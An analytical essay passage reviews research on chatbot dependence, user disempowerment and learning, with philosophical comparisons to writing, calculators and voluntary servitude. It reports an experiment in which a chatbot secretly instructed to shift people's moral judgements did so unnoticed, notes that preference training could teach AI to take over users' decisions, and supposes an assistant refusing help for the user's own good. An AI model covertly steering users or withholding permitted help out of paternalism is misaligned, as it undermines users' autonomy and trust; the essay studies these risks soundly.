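*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of emotional dependence described here, run by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who talked to it for longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers allowed for their starting scores.

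The researchers did not assign people to talk for longer, so loneliness may have caused heavy use instead of the reverse. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, and dependence started low, at about 1.5 on a 1-to-5 scale. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who spend hours a day with an AI companion. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which uses the same four-week design, reports that such support shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it.

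The conversations with Claude contain more extreme examples. Some users asked whether to shower or eat first, said they could not make decisions alone, and worried about reaching their message limit. These users had clearly become dependent, but that does not establish whether anyone was exploiting their dependence.

### Who does the steering

The clearest evidence of control comes from a small experiment, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026). Fifty-three people rated moral scenarios, then discussed some of them with a chatbot secretly instructed to make their judgements stricter or more lenient. Their ratings moved in the intended direction, and the effect was larger two weeks later, though their views on punishment did not change. They did not notice the attempt to influence them. With so few people, the size of the effect is uncertain. The result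 also differs from that of the eight-week political experiment, in which covert persuasion had almost no effect, perhaps because the conversations about moral scenarios were entirely about the judgements the chatbot was trying to change.

Bastani and colleagues' experiment also shows how much power a designer has, although it was not a study of control. GPT Base and GPT Tutor used the same underlying model but had different instructions, which the students could not see. Those instructions accounted for much of the difference between learning less and learning as much as before.

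A company might steer people without meaning to. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them. Developers often use people's preferences to train AI, so a system could learn to take over users' decisions because they like it when it does. Even if the company didn't plan this, it can still change the system whenever it wants, which makes the company a potential master in the republican sense.

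| Study | Skill | Dependence | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Mathematics exam | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Unaided problem-solving | No | No |
| Rismanchian and colleagues | Retention of mathematics | No | No |
| Kosmyna and colleagues | In part, through recall of essays | No | No |
| Fang and colleagues | No | By questionnaire | No |
| Sharma and colleagues | No | Signs of it in conversations | Mostly the potential for distorted judgement |
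| Shaw and Nave | No | No | In part, through acceptance of planted errors |
| *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* | No | No | Deliberate shifts in moral ratings |

No study in the table followed the same people through all three steps of the argument: handing over their judgement, losing the ability to judge, and coming under someone's control. The argument combines results from different people doing different things.

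### Writing, calculators and AI

People have worried about relying on tools for thinking since at least the fourth century BC. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian god, Theuth, who offers King Thamus the invention of writing as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that writing will make people forgetful, because they will rely on marks outside themselves, and that they will seem wise without being so. He was probably right about memory, but writing also let people compare arguments and keep knowledge that no one could have memorized.

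Calculators are a more recent example. The education researcher Aimee Ellington reviewed 54 studies in 2003 and found that calculators generally did not harm students' skills, and often helped when students could use them in both lessons and tests. A sceptic can reasonably expect the same of AI once schools have adjusted.

AI differs from a calculator most obviously in how much it can do. A student with a calculator still has to work out which sum to do, whereas a chatbot can solve the whole problem. Someone who can't do long division without a calculator can still judge for himself whether a politician is lying. But if he asks a chatbot about the division, the politician and whether to trust the chatbot, he may have no independent way to check any of its answers.

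Socrates also complained that a text can't answer questions and always says the same thing. AI can answer questions and vary its replies, but a fixed text protects readers because nobody can change their copy after they have learned to trust it. An AI company can change its model overnight for everyone who uses it. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) argues that chatbots create new and larger risks because they can adapt to a user, remember personal details and seem human. These properties could also make persuasion easier.

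A user can still leave an AI assistant fairly easily, by switching to a competitor or running an open-weight model whose developer can't alter the copy on his computer. Leaving could become harder if one assistant held years of his records and his employer, bank and doctor all required him to use it.

Kant's pastor may be a better comparison for AI than the calculator. Priests, parties and newspapers have long given persuasive advice on many subjects, and some made it hard to leave, but many people still learned to argue with them. AI has more precedent than the calculator comparison suggests, though no pastor could privately advise hundreds of millions of people at once.

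### Teaching designs that preserved learning

GPT Tutor avoided most of the harm by making students do the next step themselves. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students. It tested AI tutoring within mastery practice, where students aim for three correct answers in a row. Mastery practice alone did not improve later test results. When AI was added, results improved somewhat, mainly on material the students had practised, but the gains were only marginally significant.

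Human supervision may help too. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* describes a trial in which human tutors checked replies from LearnLM, an AI tutor, before students saw them. The tutors approved 76% with little or no editing. On later, harder topics, students who had used LearnLM succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 61% for those with human tutors alone and 56% for those who got fixed hints. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* reports that in another trial, students with an AI tutor scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on exams when an algorithm adjusted the difficulty of the problems to each student than when everyone got the same sequence. Both groups used AI, so the trial doesn't show that AI was better than none.

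These results count against the idea that using AI inevitably weakens people. They apply less to adults choosing a job or a partner, because these adults have no teacher and can pick an assistant that simply tells them what to do. An assistant that refused to do this, for the user's own good, might protect his judgement, but its designers would still be deciding how much help he should have.

### When a chosen dependence becomes servitude

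A condition can be servitude even if a person chose it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody should be free to sell himself into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that justified letting him choose. But people often choose to rely on others without becoming their slaves, as when a patient follows a good doctor's advice about an illness he could never have diagnosed himself.

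A patient who relies on his doctor's judgement has no master, because if he doubts her he can get a second opinion, refuse treatment or complain to a regulator, and she has duties that she can't change at will. A man who relies on a chatbot has no master either, as long as he can check its advice elsewhere and easily stop using it, though Kant would call his reliance immaturity. If one company controlled all his sources of advice and he could no longer manage without them, La Boétie's "voluntary servitude" would describe his condition fairly well.

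Few people seem to be in that position now, because leaving is still fairly easy and severe cases were rare in the conversations with Claude. The argument is stronger for children who grow up with an assistant that always answers, because they could miss the practice in judgement that today's adults had before they began to delegate.
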